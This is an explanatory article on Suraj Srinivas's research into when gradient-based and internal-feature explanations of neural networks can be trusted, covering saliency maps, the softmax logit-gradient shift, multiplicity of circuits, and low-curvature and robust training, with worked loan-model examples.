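# Suraj Srinivas on when explanations of AI models can be trusted, and what that means for oversight

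## Who Suraj Srinivas is and what he has said about explanations

Suraj Srinivas is a machine-learning researcher at Bosch Research in Sunnyvale, California. He studies whether the explanations people draw from neural networks describe what those networks do. In a 2026 personal blog post, *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, he argues that training a model by penalising wrong outputs leaves its gradients and internal features largely unconstrained. Many explanation methods read these gradients and features, so two models that behave alike can yield different explanations, a problem he calls multiplicity. He proposes training models so that their internals carry meaning, because structure that arises by accident is unreliable.

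Srinivas studies post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training by a method separate from the model. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short scorecard.

### A loan model and its explanations

Take a lender whose neural network sorts applicants into two classes, "repays" and "defaults". A model that sorts inputs into classes is a classifier. To keep the numbers small, suppose it uses two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and computes one score for each class:

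- repay score = 0.5 × income − 1 × debt + 1
- default score = 0.5 × debt − 1

These raw scores are called logits. An applicant who earns $60,000 and owes $20,000 gets a repay logit of 2 and a default logit of 0. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. This applicant's probability of repayment is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 88%. During training, developers compare such probabilities with what past borrowers did and adjust the network to reduce the error.

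An input-gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as each input feature changes slightly. For the repay logit, it is 0.5 for income and −1 for debt, so another $10,000 of debt lowers the score by one point. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, call this a logit-gradient when the output is a logit. In a real network, these rates vary from one applicant to another, and a gradient describes the model only near one input.

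A feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to show how much the model relied on it. For an image, the features are pixels, and a saliency map displays their scores as a picture. In slides for a November 2019 talk in Lausanne, Srinivas and Fleuret named two groups who want such maps: people who must act on a network's diagnosis of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and engineers who want to know why a network labels a photograph "gray whale" so that they can build a better network.

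The same slides raise the question of what "importance" means. On a local reading, a feature is important if a slight change to it changes the output a lot. On a global reading, a feature's importance is the size of its contribution to the output. For the loan applicant, both readings correctly describe the same model, but they rank the features differently. Debt matters twice as much as income locally, but income ranks first globally because it adds 3 points to the repay logit while debt subtracts 2.

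Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model does, and it has the same problem. One test is to change a feature slightly. Adding $10,000 of debt cuts the repayment probability from 88% to 62%, while removing $10,000 of income cuts it only to 82%, which favours an explanation that ranks debt first. Another test is to delete a feature by setting it to zero. Deleting income drops the probability to 27% and deleting debt raises it to 99%, which favours an explanation that ranks income first. Anyone who calls an explanation "faithful" therefore needs to name the test they used. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases but insufficient, since a correct explanation can still be too coarse to help anyone.

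### Career

Srinivas worked on making neural networks smaller before he turned to explanations. According to his CV, he studied electronics in Bangalore and wrote a master's thesis on compact network architectures at the Indian Institute of Science. He then did a doctorate in Switzerland at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, and the Idiap Research Institute, advised by François Fleuret. From January 2022 to August 2024 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard with Himabindu Lakkaraju, a co-author on most of his later papers about explanations. He joined Bosch in November 2024. He says on his homepage that he now works on computer vision for autonomous driving, and he lists interpretability as a broad interest.

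Srinivas's doctoral thesis, *Gradient-based Methods for Deep Model Interpretability* (2021), already contains both parts of his later view. He first treats gradients as a useful record of a model's local behaviour that can be used to train a small "student" network to imitate a "teacher" from fewer examples. He then turns to a new kind of saliency map. In the last part, he asks why input-gradients are informative at all, given that their structure "may as well be arbitrary".

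### The full-gradient method

Srinivas's work on explanations began with saliency maps. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved that no saliency map can capture both local and global importance.

The proof concerns piecewise-linear networks, which include the many networks built from ReLU units (a ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero). Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear formula in each one, like the formula for the loan applicant. The local requirement, which the paper calls weak dependence, is that the map inside a region should depend only on that region's formula. The global requirement, called completeness, is that one must be able to recover the model's output from the map and the input together.

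A linear formula with D features has D + 1 numbers, one weight for each feature plus a constant called the bias. A saliency map has only D numbers, so two different formulas must sometimes have the same map, and then no rule can recover the right output for both from the map. In the loan model, raising the constant in the repay score from 1 to 3 raises the logit by two points but leaves the input-gradient unchanged. The result has exceptions, such as networks with no biases, but Srinivas and Fleuret regard these as corner cases.

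They illustrate this drawback using integrated gradients, a popular method that satisfies completeness. It adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Their toy function has two inputs and equals 3x₁ + x₂ whenever both exceed 1, so in that region the output is always three times as sensitive to x₁. Yet integrated gradients scores the two features 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking flips even though the formula is the same at both points, because the line from the reference input crosses another region.

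Their way out was to stop insisting on one score per input feature. For a ReLU network f with input x and biases b, they proved that

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

The first term multiplies each feature by its input-gradient and adds up the results. The second does the same for every bias in the network. For the loan applicant, this gives 2 = (3 − 2) + 1, with the last 1 credited to the bias and to neither feature. A deep network has biases at neurons throughout its layers, and a neuron in an image network responds to a patch of pixels, so the bias scores can capture the importance of groups of pixels. The paper gives the example of a bicycle, which a viewer can still recognise when any single pixel of the wheel is missing, but may not when the whole wheel is missing. The full set of scores, called the full-gradient, satisfies both requirements.

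It is also far too large to look at, so for image networks Srinivas and Fleuret compress it into a single saliency map, FullGrad. They take the absolute value of the scores at each layer, rescale them from 0 to 1, stretch them to the size of the image and add them together. They acknowledge that FullGrad loses the guarantee, because it is a saliency map and their own theorem applies to it.

The remaining evidence for FullGrad is experimental. In one test, on the ImageNet photo collection, Srinivas and his co-author blacked out the pixels each method ranked least important and measured how much the network's output changed. FullGrad caused the smallest change, ahead of plain input-gradients, integrated gradients and two other methods. They removed the least important pixels because an earlier version of the test, which removed the most important ones, had failed to distinguish several methods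 from random deletion; scattered black pixels disrupt a network's output wherever they fall. In a second test, on the smaller CIFAR-100 images, they removed the pixels each method ranked highest and trained a new network on what was left. Accuracy fell most when FullGrad chose the pixels. They acknowledge that neither test is perfect; in the second, the retrained network can pick up cues that the original ignored.

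The ranking also depended on the task. When the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, the standard FullGrad recipe did poorly because it takes absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against a digit. A version that kept the signs did much better on this task but worse on the two main tests. Srinivas and Fleuret advised users to choose the recipe to suit the measure that matters in their field, which is sensible but leaves "faithful" without a fixed meaning. They also suggested defining clear metrics and then training models to satisfy them, an idea Srinivas has returned to since.

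### From a method to a critique

In their 2021 ICLR paper, Srinivas and Fleuret showed that one can alter a classifier's logit-gradients at will without changing any of its probabilities. They advised practitioners to avoid tools that use logits and logit-gradients where possible, and listed FullGrad, their own 2019 method, among them. Srinivas puts the result more strongly in *Research themes*, a page of one-line summaries on his website, where he describes popular methods as "producing attributions independent of the model". The paper supports the narrower claim that logit-gradients depend on the model's logits, which contain information that the probabilities do not determine.

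Srinivas then gave talks on the subject. His CV lists "Pitfalls and Opportunities with Feature Attribution Methods" at Vanderbilt University and at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in the summer of 2022, but doesn't describe what he said. He also gave a related talk at MERL, Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory. MERL's *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2023) includes his abstract, which combines three papers into one argument.

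The argument starts from earlier work in which Srinivas, Tessa Han and Lakkaraju found that several popular post hoc methods, including LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods, share an approach. They fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and report the simple model's coefficients. Srinivas calls this local function approximation on his publications page. A "no free lunch" theorem from the same work shows that no single method gives the best fit for every choice of neighbourhood. A user who picks a method therefore also picks which changes to the input count, usually without noticing.

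The critique of gradients is about which probability an explanation reflects. People normally read an explanation as being about p(y|x), the probability of a class given the input. In the lender's case, this is how likely the applicant is to repay. According to the abstract, many common methods rely instead on p(x|y), a model of what inputs of each class look like, which here means how typical the applicant's file is among people who repay. A feature could be typical of good borrowers and still play little part in the lender's decision.

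Srinivas proposes to remedy this by training networks with low curvature, meaning that their gradients change slowly from one input to the next. In the abstract, he says that this training will improve robustness, stabilize gradients and "resolve" the problem. Stability alone would not resolve it, because a gradient can be stable across inputs and still describe p(x|y). The claim that low curvature solves the problem therefore needs more support than an abstract can give.

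### Teaching, workshops and the writing of 2026

That same spring, Srinivas taught a graduate course at Harvard University with Lakkaraju and Jiaqi Ma, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The course introduced feature attributions one week and covered their pitfalls and evaluation the next.

He also helped organise two workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences: *XAI in Action* in 2023, on practical uses of explainable AI (XAI), and *Interpretable AI* in 2024. Between the two, he helped start the Theory of Interpretable AI Seminar with Michal Moshkovitz and Tim van Erven. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal post from June, Srinivas (2026) recalls that the 2023 workshop received few papers on real applications, even though the organisers had asked for them. His favourite of the few used explanations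 to improve the manufacture of solar cells.

One of Srinivas's two strands of writing from 2026 began with a guest lecture on the failures of feature attribution. Semenova's Rutgers University course schedule, *Interpretable and Explainable AI*, lists the lecture on 9 March. Srinivas says the lecture helped him articulate the multiplicity problem. In the blog post that followed, which he wrote alone, he extended his criticism from gradients to the internal features that many researchers now study in language models.

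The other strand is the ICML position paper in which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and eight co-authors ask the field to settle its definitions and evaluations before it produces more methods. Srinivas introduces the paper in his June post, but warns that his co-authors may not share the post's reflections. He asks there whether researchers have made any quantifiable claims about models that have held up, and answers, "I'm not sure."

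## Why the same behaviour can yield different explanations

### Different methods

Two people can explain the same model decision differently simply because they used different methods. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed that eight popular attribution methods are all forms of local function approximation. The methods differ only in what counts as "near" the input and in how they measure the approximation error.

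Write f for the model, x₀ for the input in question and ξ for a random change to that input. A method draws its changes from some distribution Z, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood. From a class G of simple models, it then picks the one with the lowest average error:

g* = the g in G that minimises E_{ξ∼Z} [ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here E is the average over the changes, and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f. The loss must be zero exactly when f and g agree on every changed input. (Some methods compare gradients instead of outputs, so f and g may still differ by a constant when the loss is zero.) For all eight methods, G is the class of linear models, and the explanation is the weights of g*.

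The loan model makes the differences concrete. Its repay score was 0.5 × income − 1 × debt + 1, and the applicant had an income of 6 and a debt of 2. Leaving the constant aside, the eight methods give these scores:

| Method | How it changes the input | What the simple model has to match | Income, debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs | 0.5, −1 |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients | 0.5, −1 |
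| Vanilla Gradients | Adds vanishingly small noise | Gradients | 0.5, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Shrinks the whole input towards zero | Gradients | 3, −2 |
| Gradient × Input | Shrinks the whole input very slightly | Gradients | 3, −2 |
| LIME | Sets random groups of features to zero, favouring small changes | Outputs | 3, −2 |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random groups of features to zero, with weights from game theory | Outputs | 3, −2 |
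| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | Drop in output | 3, −2 |

The loan model is linear, so a linear explanation can match it everywhere. Most networks are not linear, and for them Han and colleagues proved their "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, that any model in G can achieve when approximating f. If an explanation is accurate to within some small ε in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G). The proof constructs this second neighbourhood by drawing a straight line from x₀ to the input where the explanation errs most.

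Suppose a model computes |x| for inputs between −3 and 3, and a user wants an explanation at x = 1. The explanation g(x) = x matches the model exactly for every positive input. But at x = −3 the model outputs 3 and the explanation predicts −3, an error of 6. The best straight line for the whole range is flat at 1.5, and its error never exceeds 1.5. The theorem guarantees an error of at least 1.5 somewhere, and the error at x = −3 is four times that.

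The theorem holds for any model, any type of data and any valid loss, and it is trivial only when d(f, G) is zero. But it proves only that a bad neighbourhood exists. That neighbourhood may extend to inputs that no user cares about, so the theorem alone doesn't show that methods will conflict in ordinary use.

Han and colleagues used World Health Organization data on life expectancy (2,938 observations, 20 features) and data on home-equity credit from the scoring company FICO (9,871 applications, 24 features). On each dataset they trained one linear or logistic model and three neural networks, then explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases. In one experiment, they either zeroed the features that each explanation method ranked lowest or added random noise to them. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients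 and Gradient × Input did best when features were zeroed, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when noise was added. Which methods did best therefore depended largely on the choice of test.

Han and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing a method, which they call model recovery. If the model is simple enough to belong to G, the explanation should be the model. For continuous data such as income, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients pass because they return the true weights of 0.5 and −1. Integrated Gradients would also pass without its final multiplication by the input. In their test on a linear model of life expectancy, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered the weights, while the five multiplicative methods returned the weights times the inputs.

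For yes-or-no data, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. They advise against these three for continuous data, even after rescaling, because zeroing a feature compares only two of its values. A model that computes sin(πx) outputs zero at both x = 1 and x = 0, so Occlusion gives x a score of zero even though the output rises to 1 in between. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values.

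Model recovery is a reasonable sanity check, but methods that measure global importance, which give scores of 3 and −2, fail it. Users who accept this check must still decide which neighbourhood matters to them.

The framework also assumes that everyone agrees on what f is. For a classifier, there are at least two candidates for f, the logits and the probabilities. An explanation can approximate a logit perfectly and still mislead a user who cares about the probability. Han and colleagues left FullGrad and the popular Grad-CAM out of their framework partly for this reason.

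### Different gradients

The trouble with logits comes from the softmax function. Take any function g(x) of the input and add it to every logit. As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, the probability of class i stays the same:

e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = (e^g · e^fᵢ) / (e^g · Σⱼ e^fⱼ) = e^fᵢ / Σⱼ e^fⱼ

The factor e^g appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be anything.

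A classifier with two input features, a and b, might have logits f₁ = 2a and f₂ = 0. The gradient of f₁ is (2, 0), which correctly shows that only a matters. Adding g = 10b to both logits changes f₁ to 2a + 10b, with gradient (2, 10), so a saliency map would show b as five times as important as a. Yet the probability of the first class is still e^(2a) / (e^(2a) + 1), which is 88% at a = 1 whatever the value of b.

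Training with the usual loss does not prevent this, because the loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. The two classifiers would score identically on every test set. Srinivas and Fleuret's slides show the same photograph with two gradient maps, one from a standard network and one from a network with "fooled" gradients.

A deletion test can repeat the error. With b = 1, setting b to zero lowers f₁ by 10 points, which seems to confirm that b is important, but the probability does not change. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy when deleting pixels to test a saliency map.

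Explaining the difference between the logits, rather than a single logit, solves the softmax problem. The difference f₁ − f₂ is 2a in both versions of the classifier, so its gradient is (2, 0) in both, and the gradients of the probabilities also agree. But a more general problem remains, which Srinivas and Fleuret describe in an appendix. Adding 0.01 · sin(10,000a) to f₁ alone changes the logit by at most 0.01 and the probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The slope of the added term, however, is 100 · cos(10,000a), so the gradient of the difference with respect to a now ranges from −98 to 102 instead of being 2 everywhere.

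Wherever the sine is zero, the old and new classifiers agree exactly, but their gradients differ by the full 100. Srinivas has this kind of case in mind when he writes that two models can agree on infinitely many predictions but "diverge significantly in their gradients". The possible gap also grows with the number of input features, so it can be larger for images than for tables with few columns. The gap matters most when a classifier is very confident, because the loss and its gradient are then close to zero and a little noise left over from training can outweigh them.

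If a were income in the loan model, the ripple would rise and fall about every $6. SmoothGrad averages gradients over a neighbourhood, and noise of $100 would cancel the ripple almost entirely. A reader of Srinivas's post asked whether integrated gradients also avoid the problem. In these examples, they avoid the ripple but not the softmax shift. They add up slopes along a path, so the ripple changes a's score by at most 0.01. But averaging doesn't remove the softmax shift, so integrated gradients applied to a logit would still credit b with 10b.

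Another reader objected to Srinivas's framing, arguing that the problem is more that models agree "nearly everywhere of interest" than that they agree at infinitely many points. LIME and gradients partly measure what a model does on inputs that never occur, such as implausible rows in a table or photographs with random speckle. A developer can change the model's behaviour on these inputs without anyone noticing.

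The objection fits images well, but not the ripple in income, where every income along the way is realistic. Even where it applies, it does little to defend the explanations, because the eight methods probe a model by deleting features and adding noise. Part of their evidence therefore comes from inputs where training did little to constrain the model's behaviour. To fix this, Srinivas proposes training models to be smooth, which limits how far their gradients can stray.

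*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about complex models. A user given one local explanation can deduce nothing about the decision function unless the developer also vouches that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs.

### Different internal features

Many researchers who study language models use mechanistic interpretability, in which they try to work out a network's algorithm from its internal features, the patterns of activity in its intermediate layers. Srinivas argues that this approach faces the same multiplicity problem as gradients, because one can scramble a layer with an invertible transform and undo the scrambling later in the network without changing the model's behaviour.

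Suppose an inner layer of the loan network has one neuron that carries income (6) and another that carries debt (2), and the next layer computes 0.5 × income − debt, which is 1. An engineer could replace the pair with neurons that carry their sum (8) and their difference (4), and have the next layer compute 0.75 × difference − 0.25 × sum. The result is still 1, and the two versions agree for every other applicant too, but neither neuron now stands for income or debt. Setlur, in *feature manifolds*, gives the equivalent for a language model. Each layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream, and rotating that stream, along with all the matrices that read from or add to it, doesn't change what the model does.

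Srinivas calls the general point obvious and somewhat well known, and he had blogged about it more than two years earlier in *Is mechanistic interpretability feasible*. His newer post discusses two common defences. The "privileged basis" defence is that parts of the architecture single out individual neurons. For example, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so one can't mix two neurons before it and just unmix them afterwards. The "linear representation hypothesis" is that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the network's activity, or weighted sums of neurons. The hypothesis would still hold in the loan example, where income is half the sum plus half the difference, but it could fail under a more complicated transform.

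Srinivas answers that both are important observations about structure that training wasn't designed to produce, and that "relying on accidental structure" makes interpretation prone to failure. He offers no experiment on internal features, so evidence of how dependable this structure is has to come from other people's work. He also leaves open which training constraints would produce more dependable structure.

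That work mostly supports him on linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a standard test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher translates the network's inner state into the algorithm's variables, swaps in values from another input, and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network passes for any algorithm. In its experiments, untrained language models with random weights scored 100% on the test for a task that involves picking the right person's name to complete a sentence. Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this, but the test is then only as reliable as the assumption that the network represents the variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that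 simpler translations sufficed as training went on, which suggests that training organises the features to some degree.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenged the assumption that directions are concepts. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength applied. If directions were concepts, adding more of the vector should have produced more of the same concept. Hewitt optimised the vector to switch tasks, so the result shows that such vectors are possible but is little evidence of how models usually store concepts. Hewitt accepts that some directions may well be linear.

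Even a single fixed network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They then enumerated its circuits, the parts of the network that can compute XOR on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of about 536 valid interpretations as logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

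Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for the same internals, which is a different problem from the one in Srinivas's post, where many possible internals could lie behind one behaviour. Training a model to have tidier features would not automatically solve this problem, although the number of explanations fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, up to four. They acknowledge that toy networks may differ from large ones, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

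Studies of real language models disagree about how much the extra explanations matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which makes the multiplicity fairly harmless. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), defensible changes to the analysis led to circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) may explain part of the conflict. Across three model families, alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The method also mattered, since setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' values with resampled ones. This matters to users because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains, explanations that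 fit the observed data equally well can diverge without limit on new data.

The strongest evidence against Srinivas's pessimism concerns single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures are a working hypothesis, and they depend on the threshold for counting weak activity and on what counts as a single job.

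Other work from November 2026 has similar results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

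These findings don't refute the claim that behaviour leaves internals undetermined, since one can still build the scrambled network. But they make "arbitrary" a poor description of the neurons that ordinary training produces, and they support the privileged-basis defence more than Srinivas allows. They conflict less with the rotation argument, which concerns the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra concepts into overlapping directions in that stream, but not in the neurons.

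Cammarata's work on an older image model, InceptionV1, partly supports Srinivas's argument that design can make a network legible. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer made sense at first, but 99–100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. However, the people who introduced those improvements wanted better learning, and the legibility was a side effect.

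A network can also be too complex to follow even when its individual neurons are legible. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions nearly intact. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, far more than a person can follow. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), also pseudonymous, argued that Goodfire's results depend on the texts it used, and asked for tests on gibberish, novel patterns and malicious prompts. Structure that nobody trained for seems most likely to break down on those inputs.

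## What makes gradient explanations more reliable

The gradients of ordinary image classifiers often trace the object in the picture, even though training leaves gradients so free that we would expect saliency maps to look like static. Since 2020, Srinivas has studied why this happens and how to strengthen whatever causes it. On his website, he sums up two of his 2023 papers by calling model robustness "a key factor in producing faithful attributions". A robust model's output changes little when its input changes slightly.

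### Gradients as a picture of the data

Srinivas and Fleuret began with another way to read a classifier's logits. A logit can serve as a log-density, a measure of how common an input is within a class. If all C classes are equally common, then

p(x | y = i) = C · e^(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the densities add up properly. Putting these densities into Bayes' rule gives back the softmax formula, so every softmax classifier contains such an implicit density model. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the constants:

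∇ₓ log p(x | y = i) = ∇ₓ fᵢ(x)

The logit-gradient therefore shows which small changes would make an input more typical of class i. In the loan model, another $10,000 of debt lowers the repay logit by 1. This implies that, among people who repay, files with the extra debt are e⁻¹, or 0.37, times as common as files without it. The lender's decision also depends on how common such files are among people who default, which the gradient of the repay logit leaves out. The softmax shift changes these implied densities but not the decision.

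Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis was that gradients look sensible when the implicit density model happens to be close to the true distribution of the data. To test it, they needed to raise and lower this density alignment. They raised it with score-matching, which trains a model to minimise

J = E[½ ‖∇ₓ log p_model(x) − ∇ₓ log p_data(x)‖²]

Nobody knows the true gradient in the second term, but a standard rewriting replaces it with the model's own first and second derivatives. In effect, training pushes each real image towards a peak of the density, where the slope is flat and the density falls away on all sides. Second derivatives take a lot of computation for images, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated them by adding a little noise to an image and measuring how much the logit changed. They also had to add a penalty to stop the model from putting an infinitely sharp peak in the density at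 every training image.

They trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, including one with score-matching, one with the reverse objective to lower alignment, and one with a penalty on the length of the gradient. To check the density models, they started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise the logit of a chosen class, and tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the results.

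| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Score-matching lowered accuracy by almost six points, although other settings raised it to 75.37%, with 85.64% of the images recognised. The gradient penalty did surprisingly well for a method that doesn't model density explicitly, and Srinivas and Fleuret did not establish why.

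The explanations improved along with the density models. When the researchers deleted the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest, the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept the most accuracy and the anti-score-matched network kept the least. A robust network might tolerate missing pixels whatever the quality of its explanations, so the researchers also used the four networks' rankings to delete pixels from images shown to the ordinary network. The rankings from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks worked better than those from the ordinary network's own gradients.

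This result supports the hypothesis, but it is a problem for anyone who wants faithful explanations, because a ranking taken from a different model scored higher as an explanation of the ordinary network than that network's own gradients did. The test may partly reward rankings for locating the object.

Srinivas and Fleuret state in their poster that the structure of saliency maps depends on p(x|y) and not on p(y|x), "which they are used to interpret". Score-matching improves only the picture of p(x|y), and they did not conclude that alignment makes gradients faithful to the decision rule. The same distinction explains their warning about deletion tests that track logits. The change in a logit is the log of the ratio of the altered image's density to the original's, so such a test measures whether the altered image is still typical of its class.

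For some purposes, the user wants a picture of the class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the 2021 result as a reason to use a robust classifier's gradients to steer an image generator towards a class.

### Smoother networks

Gradients of probabilities avoid the softmax shift but not the ripple from the earlier example. Srinivas's remedy for the ripple is low curvature.

Suppose two functions of one variable never differ by more than e, and their second derivatives never exceed L in magnitude. If their slopes differ by s at some point, that difference can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance, so it takes at least s/(2L) on either side to disappear. Over that stretch, the gap between the functions changes by at least s²/(2L). The gap must stay between −e and e, so it can change by at most 2e, which means s can be at most 2√(eL). With e = 0.01 and L = 1, the slopes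 differ by at most 0.2. The earlier ripple could change the slope by 100 only because its second derivative reached a million. The bound is a standard inequality, not one of Srinivas's theorems, but it shows why smoothness limits multiplicity.

In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) set out to train such networks cheaply. They defined normalised curvature as the size of the second derivatives divided by the size of the gradient, so that multiplying a function by ten doesn't make it count as more curved. They then proved that a network's curvature is limited by the curvatures and slopes of its layers, which lets a developer control the whole by controlling the parts. In place of ReLU they used a smooth unit:

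s(x) = (1/β) · log((1 + e^(βx)) / 2)

For large β, the activation function is close to a ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. As β approaches zero, the function approaches the straight line x/2. Training adjusts β for each layer and penalizes large values. Other constraints limit how far each layer can stretch its input.

On CIFAR-100, Srinivas and colleagues reduced average curvature from 270.89 in a standard network to 69.50 in a low-curvature one, and to 25.30 when they added a gradient penalty. Accuracy barely changed, at 77.42%, 77.30% and 77.29% respectively. When an input moves a small distance, the relative change in the gradient is roughly at most the curvature times that distance. A step of 0.01 could therefore change the gradient by up to about 270% in the standard network and 25% in the one with the gradient penalty. When the researchers added random noise to images, the gradients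 of low-curvature networks were about ten times as stable as those of the standard network.

They compared this with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors. Adversarial training took about 500 seconds per pass through the data, against 350 for the smoothest network and 100 for the standard one. The adversarially trained network kept 64.70% accuracy under a moderate attack, compared with 63.36% for the smoothest network and 37.55% for the standard one.

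Low curvature does not prevent the softmax shift, because the function 10b from the earlier example is a straight line and so has no curvature. Srinivas and colleagues therefore worked with gradients of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities. Their method does not cover self-attention layers, which are central to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) has since compared ways of stabilising gradient attributions in vision transformers. The best-ranked method worked with ordinary ReLU units, so smooth units are not essential.

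### Robustness away from realistic images

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Realistic images occupy a thin surface among them, called the data manifold. A small change can move an image along this surface, such as a slight turn of a bird's head, or off it, such as added speckle. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argued that gradients look meaningful when a model reacts less to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

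To define this off-manifold robustness, add random noise u to an input and let u_off be the part of the noise that points off the surface. A model f is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

Suppose a model computes 2a + 10b, and b has the same value in every realistic input. Changes in b then account for 10² / (2² + 10²), or 96%, of the model's response to noise. For a model that computes 2a + b, the share is 20%.

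The gradient of 2a + 10b is (2, 10), and b also accounts for 96% of its squared length. The paper's first theorem is that these two shares are always equal when the noise is vanishingly small. A model that ignores unrealistic changes therefore has gradients that point almost entirely along the surface. For larger noise, how closely the shares match depends on how sharply the surface bends.

Another theorem is about the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the data arise. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the backgrounds are unrelated to the animal. Changing the background then changes the density of the image equally for both classes, so the change cancels when the classifier compares them. The ideal classifier's gradient is therefore zero on the background and highlights only the animal. Because the theorem is about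 p(y|x), it addresses the gap the 2021 paper left.

Real networks are not ideal. Common forms of robust training penalise sensitivity equally in every direction, but a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, and it can usually lose sensitivity off the surface without classifying less accurately. Srinivas and colleagues argue this but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

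They tested it by training networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness. They estimated the surface of realistic images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They also compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, using a similarity measure that matches human judgments well. The results fell into three regimes:

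- **Weak robustness.** The networks were accurate but reacted more to noise off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity off the surface had fallen below sensitivity along it, accuracy was still good, and the gradients most resembled those of the diffusion model.
- **Excessive robustness.** The networks also stopped reacting to realistic changes. Accuracy fell steeply and the gradients lost their resemblance.

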